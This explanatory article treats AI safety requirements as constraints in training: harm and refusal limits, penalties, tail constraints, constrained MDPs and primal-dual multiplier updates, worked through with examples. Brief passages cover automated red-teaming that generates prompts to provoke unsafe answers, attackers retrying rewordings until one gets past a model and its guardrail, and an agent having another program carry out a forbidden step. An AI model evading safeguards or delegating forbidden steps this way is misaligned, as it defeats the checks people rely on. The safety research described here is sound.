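# Formulating safety requirements as explicit constraints in machine learning systems

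## What it means to treat safety as a constraint

Suppose a chatbot's developers require that it rarely help anyone commit a crime. They can add that requirement to the quantity that training improves, where it is traded off against other goals. Or they can state it as a constraint, a condition that any acceptable system must meet however well it does otherwise. The second approach comes from constrained optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best solution within given limits.

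*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) covers algorithms for constrained optimization but notes that practitioners rarely use them to train networks, because constrained problems of that size are much harder to solve. Yet many requirements already reach developers as limits. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives acceptable safety levels, fairness limits and computing budgets as examples, often with a threshold set by someone outside the project.

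### Models, training and loss

A model, in this sense, is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, written together as θ. Training adjusts the weights over and over in the light of examples. A loss guides the adjustments: a number that is large when the model's output on an example is bad and small when it is good. With N examples and a loss ℓ for each, training looks for

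$$\min_\theta f(\theta), \qquad f(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;x_j).$$

At each step the training program works out which small change to the weights would lower f, makes that change, and starts again. The function f is the objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. (Some objectives are scores to raise instead. A minus sign turns one kind into the other.)

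A large language model is a model of this kind for text. It first learns from a very large body of writing, mostly by predicting the next fragment of a word. It is then fine-tuned, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training on additional data to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful in general. One common kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score new answers, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

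Standard RLHF uses a single score to cover qualities that conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe RLHF* that a refusal is safe but often useless. They therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, on the second. Scoring harm separately makes it possible to set a limit on it.

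### The constrained problem

The general form, in the version that Ramirez and colleagues use, is

$$\min_\theta f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\le\varepsilon_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Each $g_i$ measures something the developers want to limit, such as the share of answers that are harmful, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the limit. Their version also allows equality constraints, which safety requirements seldom need. A setting of the weights is feasible if it meets every constraint, and the solution is the feasible setting with the lowest $f$. An infeasible setting is rejected however low its $f$, though practitioners usually tolerate tiny numerical violations.

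The slack is the distance left before the limit, $\varepsilon_i-g_i(\theta)$. A constraint is active when its slack is zero. Loosening an active constraint a little usually makes a better value of $f$ possible. Loosening a constraint that still has slack normally changes nothing near $\theta$.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to be as helpful as possible, but allows it to give harmful answers to at most 1% of risky requests and to refuse at most 0.5% of harmless ones. Here $f$ is a loss that falls as the answers become more helpful, $g_1$ is the rate of harmful answers with $\varepsilon_1=0.01$, and $g_2$ is the rate of needless refusals with $\varepsilon_2=0.005$. Out of 10,000 requests of each kind, the limits allow 100 harmful answers and 50 needless refusals. The company limits refusals because an assistant that refuses everything would meet the limit on harm. The objective would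 penalize such an assistant for being unhelpful, but wouldn't rule it out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both of these quantities, measured over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic did not set the limits in the example, but we can apply them to its figures to see which real models would meet them. The harm column below is 100% minus the published rate of harmless responses. All four models ran as they do on Anthropic's consumer site, with a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation).

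| Model | Harmful answers to risky requests | Refusals of harmless requests | With limits of 1% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% | feasible |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% | over the refusal limit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 1.54% | over the refusal limit |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 0.47% | over the harm limit |

Only Fable 5.1 is feasible, with slack of 0.53 percentage points on harm and 0.16 on refusals. Opus 5 appears to meet the refusal limit, but Anthropic reports a margin of error of ±0.08 points for that figure, so the true rate could violate the limit.

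Without the system prompt, however, none of the five models tested was feasible, because their rates of harmful answers ranged from 2.91% to 5.33%. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate, and it refused no harmless requests. Its weights were the same in both tests. Feasibility therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the test, including how the grader defines harm. Anthropic graded conservatively here, and many of the answers it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

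### Two formulations without a limit

The most common alternative is a fixed penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; f(\theta)+c\,g(\theta).$$

The developers choose the weight c before training and never change it. The formula no longer contains the limit ε. Instead, c sets how much of f one unit of g is worth.

In the table, let f be the refusal rate and g the harm rate, both in per cent. The weighted sum f + cg is then 0.47 + 1.46c for Opus 5 and 1.54 + 0.80c for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 has the lower total when c is below about 1.6, and Sonnet 5 does when c is above that. Minimizing the sum therefore selects a model whatever the weight, even though the constrained problem rules out both. Ramirez and colleagues call fixed penalties the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, but a reasonable choice for mere preferences. Many algorithms for the constrained problem keep the weighted sum but raise or lower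 the weight, now called a multiplier, during training according to whether the limit holds.

The other alternative is a multi-objective problem, with neither prices nor limits:

$$\min_\theta\;\bigl(f(\theta),\,g_1(\theta),\dots,g_m(\theta)\bigr).$$

Usually no single model is best on every measure, so the answer is a set of models, each of which could improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. A Pareto improvement makes something better and nothing worse. In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses that phrase for the model's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. The step from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 in the table is also a Pareto improvement.

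A Pareto improvement is good news, but it means only that the model has moved in the right direction. If harmful answers fell from 9% to 8% and refusals stayed the same, that would be a Pareto improvement, but the model would still be far above a 1% limit. A model can also come to meet its limits without a Pareto improvement. If harmful answers fell from 2% to 0.9% while refusals rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, an assistant that had broken the company's limits would now meet them, despite refusing more often.

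### Where the constraints enter

Developers can constrain the data they generate, the model they train, and the detector they put around it. The objective and the limit differ in each case.

The data come largely from red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a system behave unsafely, in order to test or retrain it. People used to do this by hand, but a language model can now write the test prompts. A model whose only objective is to provoke the worst possible responses tends to settle on a few tricks that work. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes variety the objective instead, rewarding prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. It adds two constraints. The responses must reach a set unsafety score on average, and the prompts must not be gibberish.

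The safety constraint sets a lower limit on harm, rather than an upper one, because the data are meant to expose failures so that they can be trained away. Prompts that provoke no unsafe responses don't expose any failures. Above the threshold, the generator is not rewarded for extra harm. Zhao and colleagues see little reason to prefer a response that scores 0.96 for toxicity to one that scores 0.83, especially because the classifier that assigns the scores is imperfect.

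For the model that has to resist harmful use, the objective is helpfulness and the limit is on harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem that Dai and colleagues posed as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, r is the score from the reward model, and c is the score from the cost model (unrelated to the penalty weight above). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and answers, and τ is the limit. The middle term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from its starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

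This line contains both treatments. Drift carries a fixed penalty with weight β, which is reasonable because nobody has a requirement about drift as such. Harm has a limit, but it applies to an average score from a learned model rather than to the share of harmful answers, which the company's rule caps at 1%.

A detector is a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. It scores each request or answer and flags those that score above a cut-off. Its errors are false alarms, which are harmless items it flags, and misses, which are harmful items it lets through. A question like "How can I not bomb the test at school?" could trigger a false alarm. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes this example from XSTest, a collection that includes innocent prompts with alarming words.

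Ordinary classification minimises the overall rate of error, and *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) writes that rate out as a weighted sum. For a detector of harmful requests it is

$$R=P(\text{harmless})\times\text{false-alarm rate}+P(\text{harmful})\times\text{miss rate}.$$

Minimizing overall error works like a fixed penalty, except that the frequencies of the two classes set the weights. When harm is rare, this can favor a useless detector. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an overall error of 0.1%. A detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones has an overall error of about 1.01%, roughly ten times higher.

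The Neyman-Pearson approach, which statisticians have used for about a century to test hypotheses, replaces the sum with a limit by minimising the miss rate subject to a false-alarm rate of at most α. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) recommends it for tasks such as diagnosing disease and filtering spam, where one kind of error must be strictly limited. With α at 1%, the detector that catches 90% is feasible and beats the one that catches nothing. The constraint will normally be active, because lowering the cut-off catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so the best detector has a false-alarm rate equal to α.

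Developers choose which error gets a ceiling, and the other error can end up large, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates. If they put a ceiling on both, there may be no feasible classifier when the two kinds of item look too much alike. The paper's solution is to let the classifier leave some cases undecided, and a person or another system then has to handle those.

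A detector placed around a working model is one form of guardrail, a component that checks, blocks or changes the model's inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a guardrail in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. This guardrail refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Developers seldom rely on one guardrail alone. In its 2026 description of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of misuse after the fact.

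With layers like these, the limit on the whole system differs from the limit on each part. Suppose the company's model, by itself, gives harmful answers to 5% of risky requests. If a guardrail stops 80% of those answers, 1% of risky requests still get a harmful answer, which just meets the system's limit. Refusals from the two layers add up, so 0.3% from the model and another 0.2% from the guardrail use up the 0.5% allowance. The 80% figure is the least reliable, because it has to hold for requests that have already got past the model's training, and a disguise that works on the model may well work on the guardrail too.

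## Turning a safety requirement into a measurable limit

A training program cannot check a requirement like "The assistant must not help anyone commit a crime" in that form. Someone first has to decide what to measure, which requests to measure it on, how to combine thousands of individual results into one number, and what limit to set on that number. The same set of answers can pass or fail depending on how the results are combined.

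### What to measure, and on which requests

The simplest measurement gives unsafe actions one value and all other actions another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* that any idea of a safe action can become a constraint this way. Finding the right value for a particular action is harder, because a robot's sensors may misjudge where an obstacle is, and nobody can be certain whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Kim and colleagues therefore use a classifier to estimate the true state of affairs, and they limit the probability of a violation.

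A cost model gives a graded score instead. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on both rankings and safety labels, so harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below it. Annotators labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

The choice of requests matters as much as the score. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) gives each constraint its own data distribution, so a fairness constraint, for instance, can average over one protected group. The company in the earlier example similarly measures harm on risky requests and refusals on harmless ones. If it instead measured harm across all requests, and 1% of them were risky, an assistant that gave harmful answers to half of the risky requests would have a harm rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit.

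Averaging over the risky requests can also hide a high failure rate in one policy area. If a test covers 16 policy areas of equal size, an assistant can fail 16% of the requests in one area, fail none elsewhere, and still average 1%. Separate limits for each area would catch this, but they would replace one constraint with 16.

### From a thousand costs to one number

Suppose a cost model scores 1,000 answers. It gives 980 of them a cost of −1 and the other 20 a cost of +10. The same answers pass or fail depending on which quantity the developers limit:

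| Quantity | Value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single cost | +10 | 0 | fails |
| Mean cost | −0.78 | 0 | passes |
| Share of answers with a cost above 0 | 2% | 1% | fails |
| Mean of the worst 1% | +10 | 0 | fails |
| Mean of the worst 25% | −0.12 | 0 | passes |

A per-output constraint puts the limit on every single answer:

$$c(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every request } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model may give.}$$

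Requiring every answer to be harmless comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "must not", since one harmful answer is enough to fail. It is also nearly impossible to guarantee, because a language model picks each fragment of text at random from a probability distribution that usually gives even very bad continuations a tiny chance. Dai and colleagues started from this requirement and, for training, replaced it with a limit on the average across answers.

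An average constraint limits the mean cost. Writing C for the cost of a randomly drawn answer, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le\tau.$$

Harmless answers can offset harmful ones here. If each harmless answer scores −1, each harmful answer scores +10, and the average score must not exceed 0, the assistant could give up to 90 harmful answers in 1,000 and still pass. If its harmless answers became safer and scored −2 each, it could give up to 166 harmful ones.

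Tightening the limit helps only as long as the costs stay the same. A mean cost of −0.89 corresponds to a 1% rate of harmful answers when each harmful answer has a cost of +10, but a 5.5% rate when each has a cost of +1.

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen, whatever they cost:

$$\Pr(C>0)\le\delta.$$

Kim and colleagues use this form, and so does the company's 1% rule. It constrains the average of a cost that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, so harmless answers can no longer receive credit. The rate doesn't measure severity. It would be 2% whether the 20 harmful answers were scored +10 or +10,000 each.

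A tail constraint limits the mean of the worst share s of outcomes, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s(C)=\frac{1}{s}\int_{1-s}^{1}Q_C(q)\,dq\le\tau.$$

$Q_C(q)$ is the cost that a share q of the answers does not exceed, so the integral covers the answers with the highest costs. When s is 1%, it covers the ten worst answers, whose mean cost is +10. When s is 5%, it covers the 20 harmful answers and 30 harmless ones, and the mean falls to +3.4. The mean reaches 0 when s is 22% and equals the ordinary mean when s is 100%.

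A tail limit of 0 is stricter than a chance constraint with the same share. If the worst 1% of answers average no more than 0, then at most 1% can be harmful, and those few can't be very bad. In the example, the tail limit would rule out even one harmful answer in 1,000, because the worst ten answers would be one at +10 and nine at −1, which average more than 0.

The choice of population also matters when measuring the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes the tail separately for each request, over the answers the model might give to it. A tail pooled over all requests could consist entirely of answers on one topic. The per-request version makes improving the tail part of the objective and sets no limit on it.

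Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue that a limit on average cost gives no guarantee about rare, severe harms such as leaks of private data. They work with a wider family, the spectral risk measures:

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 Q_C(q)\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where the weights w(q) are never negative, never fall as q rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight evenly on the top 1% gives the tail measure. The developers of a medical system could put nearly all the weight on the worst answers, while those of a general assistant could spread it more evenly.

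For training, however, Chittepu and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, usually its own starting version. Imagine both models' answers lined up from least to most costly. The new model is better in the full sense, called first-order stochastic dominance, if it costs no more at any position in the line and less at some. Because that condition is hard to optimise, the training problem uses a looser one:

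$$\int_0^1\bigl(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\theta}(q)\bigr)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The plus sign means that positions where the new model is worse count as zero. Suppose the reference model produces the 1,000 answers in the table, and the new one produces 980 answers at −2 and 20 at +12. The improvements add up to 0.98, so the new model passes with any κ up to that value, even though its harmful answers have become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a weighted version. With all the weight on the worst 2% of answers, this model would show no improvement and fail. In their experiments, models trained with their method gave less harmful answers than models trained with an average limit. However, a model that beats the reference at every position may still not be safe enough if the reference was bad.

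### Disguised requests and long tasks

People who want harmful help can reword a request until something works. A worst-case constraint covers a whole set V(x) of variants of a request x:

$$\max_{x'\in V(x)}c\bigl(x',y(x')\bigr)\le 0,$$

where y(x′) is the model's answer to the variant x′. If the 1,000 answers in the example were answers to 1,000 rewordings of one question, the maximum would be +10, and 19 of the 20 failures could disappear without changing that. The constraint covers only the variants in V(x), so a disguise that nobody put in the set doesn't count.

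The idea comes from image classification, where the variants are small changes to a picture. Adversarial training trains a classifier against the worst of these variants. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, consider this overly conservative because it worsens performance on ordinary pictures. They require the classifier to withstand most variants rather than all, which is a chance constraint over V(x). On three standard image datasets, this balanced ordinary and worst-case performance with much less computation than adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds a theoretical advantage: the method needs the same amount of data as ordinary training, while adversarial training can need arbitrarily large amounts.

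Requiring a system to handle most variants of an input correctly is sensible when the variants arise by accident, as with blur or bad lighting. It protects much less against someone who chooses the variant. If one rewording in 1,000 gets through, an attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of success, and one who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance.

Long tasks raise a different problem, because harm can build up over many steps. The standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, which brings a reward and one or more costs and leads to a new state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The aim is the highest total reward among policies that keep each expected total cost within a budget $b_j$:

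$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le b_j.$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count less. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) apply this setup to text, where the state is everything written so far and an action adds the next fragment. They learn the constraints from labelled examples because writing them by hand is difficult.

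For an AI agent that operates software, the actions would be commands. Suppose each command has a 0.5% chance of doing something forbidden, independently of the others, which satisfies a 1% limit per command. But over a task of 200 commands, the expected number of violations is 1, and 63% of tasks contain at least one. To keep that share at about 1%, the chance per command would have to be about 0.005%.

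When the cost stands for harm, discounting can understate later violations. With γ at 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts for only 13% as much as one at the start, even if both do the same damage, such as deleting a database. The formula also limits only the average over runs of the task, so a budget of 0.01 allows one violation each in 1% of runs, or ten violations in one run out of 1,000.

### Who sets the limit, and in what units

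In Kim and colleagues' framework, whoever uses the method sets both the constraints and the probability thresholds. Their example is a limit requiring a language model to produce harmful output in less than 1% of cases. A regulator could also set such a limit, since a percentage means the same thing for every model once people agree on the test and the grader.

A limit on a cost model's scores is harder to set from outside. In the cost model of Dai and colleagues, a score C stands for the probability that the answer is more harmful than an imaginary borderline answer:

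$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}.$$

A score of +1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the answer is on the wrong side of the line, and a score of +10 to 99.995%. A score of +10 therefore doesn't mean ten times as much harm as +1. Training on ranked pairs pushes worse answers towards higher scores, so the size of a score carries some information about harm, but an obvious insult could still score higher than subtly dangerous medical advice. This weakens average and tail constraints, because both use the size of a score as a measure of harm. It has less effect on a chance constraint, which depends only on the sign of the score.

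A new cost model may have a different scale, which would change the meaning of an old limit of, say, −0.5. Zero keeps its meaning because the labels "safe" and "unsafe" anchor it.

### When no model meets every limit

The company's two limits may be impossible to meet together, even if each looks reasonable alone, just as limits on both of a detector's error rates can rule out every classifier. Suppose 4% of risky requests are worded so innocently that the assistant can't tell them from 4% of the harmless ones. If it answers all of these requests, 4% of risky requests get a harmful answer. If it refuses them all, it refuses 4% of harmless requests. If it answers some and refuses the rest, the two error rates still add up to 4%. The company's limits of 1% and 0.5% add up to only 1.5%, so the assistant can't meet both, and more training on the same information won't help.

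Developers seldom know this beforehand. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains that the effect of tightening or loosening a limit depends on the type of model, the learning algorithm and the unknown distribution of the data. The usual response is to try various limits and train again each time. Resilient constrained learning, the method of Hounie and colleagues, makes the loosening part of the problem:

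$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge 0}\;f(\theta)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\le\varepsilon_i+u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the amount by which limit i gives way, and h(u) is a price that the developers set for it. The price is zero when nothing gives way and rises with every relaxation. Training stops loosening a limit when the next small step would cost as much as it gained:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i}=\lambda_i.$$

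The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how much the objective would improve if limit i were slightly looser. With the penalty $h(u)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$ on relaxing the limits, the relaxation of limit i is $u_i=\lambda_i/\beta$, so limits that are hard to meet are relaxed more than easy ones. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies this rule to constraints on the successive layers of a network.

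In the company's case, the two limits must loosen by a total of 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the assistant is about equally helpful however this total is split. If the same quadratic penalty applies to loosening either limit, each loosens by 1.25 points, to 2.25% for harm and 1.75% for refusals. If the company makes the penalty for loosening the harm limit four times as large, the limits become 1.5% for harm and 2.5% for refusals. Its managers can review these figures and approve them, or decide not to release the assistant.

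The form of the penalty for relaxing a limit affects how firmly the limit holds. A quadratic penalty is flat at zero, so the first small relaxation adds almost nothing to the objective, and a limit that holds the objective back will be relaxed slightly even when a model could have met it. That suits a preference but not a firm requirement. Adding a linear term, so that $h(u)=\gamma u+\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$ with γ now a penalty weight, keeps the limit in place unless its multiplier exceeds γ. With the linear term alone, the problem is equivalent to replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty in the objective, provided the model doesn't end up with slack. With no penalty for relaxation, the constraint has no effect.

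Hounie and colleagues tried the method on image classification and on federated learning, in which many holders of data train one model together. They found that the results were less sensitive to the limits developers first set. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, extended the idea to sequences of actions, searching for the policy and the limits together. None of these experiments involved harmful text, where the hard part may be agreeing on how heavily to penalize loosening a limit.

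### Rules written in words

Many of the best-known safety requirements for AI contain no numbers. OpenAI publishes its requirements in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes defaults, which users and developers can change, from hard rules, which they can't. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

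Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm, one of the five values, as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. In optimisation terms, this value combines a constraint with part of an objective, because the model may weigh consequences against other considerations but may not trade off a safety boundary.

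Unlike the company's limits, a firm boundary does not specify a measured quantity, a set of requests or an acceptable rate. For example, one of the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that its models should never facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Read literally, "never" is a per-output constraint that applies to every conversation with the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged in the new version.

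OpenAI measures compliance with the Spec separately, using test scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible, and has charted the results by section for successive models. The chart can show that compliance has risen, but without a limit, nobody can tell whether it is high enough.

Written rules have advantages over measurable limits, especially in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* cites such situations as a reason for organising the rules around values. Mowshowitz notes that the new spec also forbids the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A limit on harmful answers would miss an agent that had another program carry out the forbidden step, unless the developers also measured that.

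Written rules can also include a way to resolve conflicts. In the 2025 version, if two rules at the highest level conflict, the model should do nothing by default. This works because those rules are mostly prohibitions, which a model rarely breaks by doing nothing. Kim and colleagues rely on a similar fallback, assuming that a safe default action always exists. The company with a limit on refusals has no such fallback, because doing nothing also counts as a failure there.

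Companies can also loosen a written rule. In the October 2026 update, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. The public change log records the move but doesn't specify how many more unwanted side effects would be acceptable.

A company could attach a number to a firm boundary by choosing a set of test requests, a grader and a maximum rate of violations. No finite test can confirm a rate of exactly zero, so a testable maximum would have to be slightly above zero. A published limit of one in 10,000 on help with biological weapons would look a lot like permission, which may be one reason companies state such boundaries without numbers.

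## Enforcing constraints during training

Most methods for enforcing constraints in large networks use multipliers, which are penalty weights that rise while a limit is violated and fall while there is slack.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

For the problem of minimising f(θ) with each $g_i(\theta)$ at or below its limit $\varepsilon_i$, the sum of the objective and the weighted constraints is called the Lagrangian:

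$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=f(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\bigl(g_i(\theta)-\varepsilon_i\bigr),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

The constrained problem is the same as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda).$$

This follows from choosing the multipliers that maximize the sum for a fixed model. If the model violates a limit, the term in brackets is positive, so raising its multiplier increases the sum without bound. If the model meets every limit, the sum is largest when the multipliers are zero, which leaves f. The maximum is therefore infinite for infeasible models, and minimizing over θ selects the best feasible model.

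Primal-dual training approaches this solution by alternating two small updates. (The model's weights are the primal variables and the multipliers are the dual ones.) In the version that Ramirez and colleagues give, each round computes

$$\lambda_{i,t+1}=\bigl[\lambda_{i,t}+\eta_\lambda\,(g_i(\theta_t)-\varepsilon_i)\bigr]_+,$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_\theta\Bigl(\nabla f(\theta_t)+\sum_i\lambda_{i,t+1}\nabla g_i(\theta_t)\Bigr).$$

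The plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight. The two η's are step sizes.

In each round, the program measures the constrained quantity on a batch of examples. If the harm rate is 3% and the limit is 1%, the multiplier rises by 2η. If the rate is 0.5%, the multiplier falls by 0.5η, but never below zero. The program then takes an ordinary training step on the objective plus the constraints weighted by their new multipliers.

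The multiplier update needs only the value of each constraint, which the program has often computed already. Ramirez and colleagues found that training took about 5% longer than with a fixed penalty in one small test, and under 2% longer in another.

### An example by hand

Let x be an assistant's harmful-response rate in per cent. Suppose the assistant would be most useful at x = 3, because avoiding harm more strictly also costs it some good answers. The usefulness loss is (x − 3)², and the limit is x ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is

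$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda)=(x-3)^2+\lambda(x-1).$$

Suppose for now that training finds the best x for each multiplier λ exactly. The slope 2(x − 3) + λ is zero at x = 3 − λ/2. With a dual step size of 1, λ then rises by the excess, x − 1.

| Round | Multiplier λ | Harm rate x | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
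| eventually | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The excess halves each round. Nobody had to know the number 4 in advance.

The final multiplier is the rate at which the usefulness loss rises as the limit is tightened. At x = 1 the loss is 4. If the company lowers the limit to 0.9%, the loss becomes 2.1² = 4.41, an increase of 0.41 for a tenth of a percentage point, or about 4 per point. Loosening the limit to 1.1% reduces the loss by 0.39. The rate is accurate only for small changes, since lowering the limit to zero would raise the loss by 5 rather than 4. With a limit of 4%, the multiplier would stay at zero because the assistant would stop at 3% anyway.

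When there are several limits, the final multipliers show which one reduces usefulness the most per unit of tightening. Their size depends on the units, so the multiplier for a rate in per cent is a hundred times smaller than for the same rate written as a fraction.

### Overshoot and delay

The example converged smoothly because the dual step was small and each round found the best x exactly. With a dual step of 3, the harm rate would go 3, 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, crossing the limit every round as it converged.

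A real training program can't find the best model in each round, so it takes one small step and then updates the multiplier. Suppose x moves by only 0.1 times the slope in each round, with the dual step size back at 1. The harm rate first drops below 1% in round 6. By then the multiplier has reached 7.1, far above the correct value of 4. The rate keeps falling, to 0.34% in round 9, and the assistant now gives up much more usefulness than the limit requires. The multiplier returns to about 4 in round 12, but x is still only 0.53 and rising. In round 16 the assistant violates the limit again.

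This happens because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising as long as there is any violation, so it peaks just as the model comes back within the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, plotted this delay for a simulated robot and found that the multiplier lagged the cost by 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle. Badly tuned controllers that react only to accumulated error show the same pattern.

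Updating the multiplier slowly helps training converge, and proofs that the method works often require it. But as Stooke and colleagues point out, the model may then go through many unsafe versions before the multiplier is large enough to affect its behavior. That is a serious problem for a robot that learns by moving around a real room. For a chatbot that nobody uses until training is over, the main problem is deciding when to stop training.

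Stopping training at an arbitrary moment can easily produce a model that violates its constraints. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier under several fairness constraints and tracked them after its accuracy had settled. All but one of the constraints failed in 30% to 45% of the rounds, and at least one failed in 85% of them. A developer who stopped at random would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting a feasible model, meaning one that satisfies every constraint. Developers can save many versions and pick a feasible one, but there may be few when measurements are noisy and there are many constraints.

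On some problems, training doesn't converge at all. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses the standard example, in which one variable tries to raise the product xy while the other tries to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables take simultaneous gradient steps of size α, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ each time. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a per cent per step and is about 145 times larger after 1,000 steps.

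### Limits that only the average meets

Much of the theory of primal-dual training concerns the average over all rounds rather than the last model. The guarantee applies to a mixture policy, which stores the model from every round and picks one at random for each use. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that storing all these models takes a lot of memory and that any single one may badly violate the constraints.

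A mixture can meet all the limits even when none of its members does. The company allows at most 1% harmful answers and 0.5% needless refusals. Suppose training alternates between a cautious model, with 0.2% harm and 0.8% refusals, and a permissive one, with 1.8% harm and 0.1% refusals. An equal mixture of the two has 1.0% harm and 0.45% refusals, so it meets both limits, although each model alone breaks one.

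That average holds across a population of users who each ask once, but it is less reassuring if someone can repeat a request until the permissive model answers. Elenter and colleagues add that choosing a model at random makes decisions harder to explain.

If a mixture of models is acceptable, it needs at most m + 1 models to handle m constraints, as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) proved in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. Their procedure saves models during training, measures the objective and every constraint on each, and solves a small linear program to find the best probabilities for choosing each model. In one of their experiments, this reduced 100 saved models to three and lowered the error rate from 16.3% to 15.5%. Averaging the weights of the saved models into one network is simpler, but its guarantee depends on convexity, which neural networks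 lack.

### The duality gap

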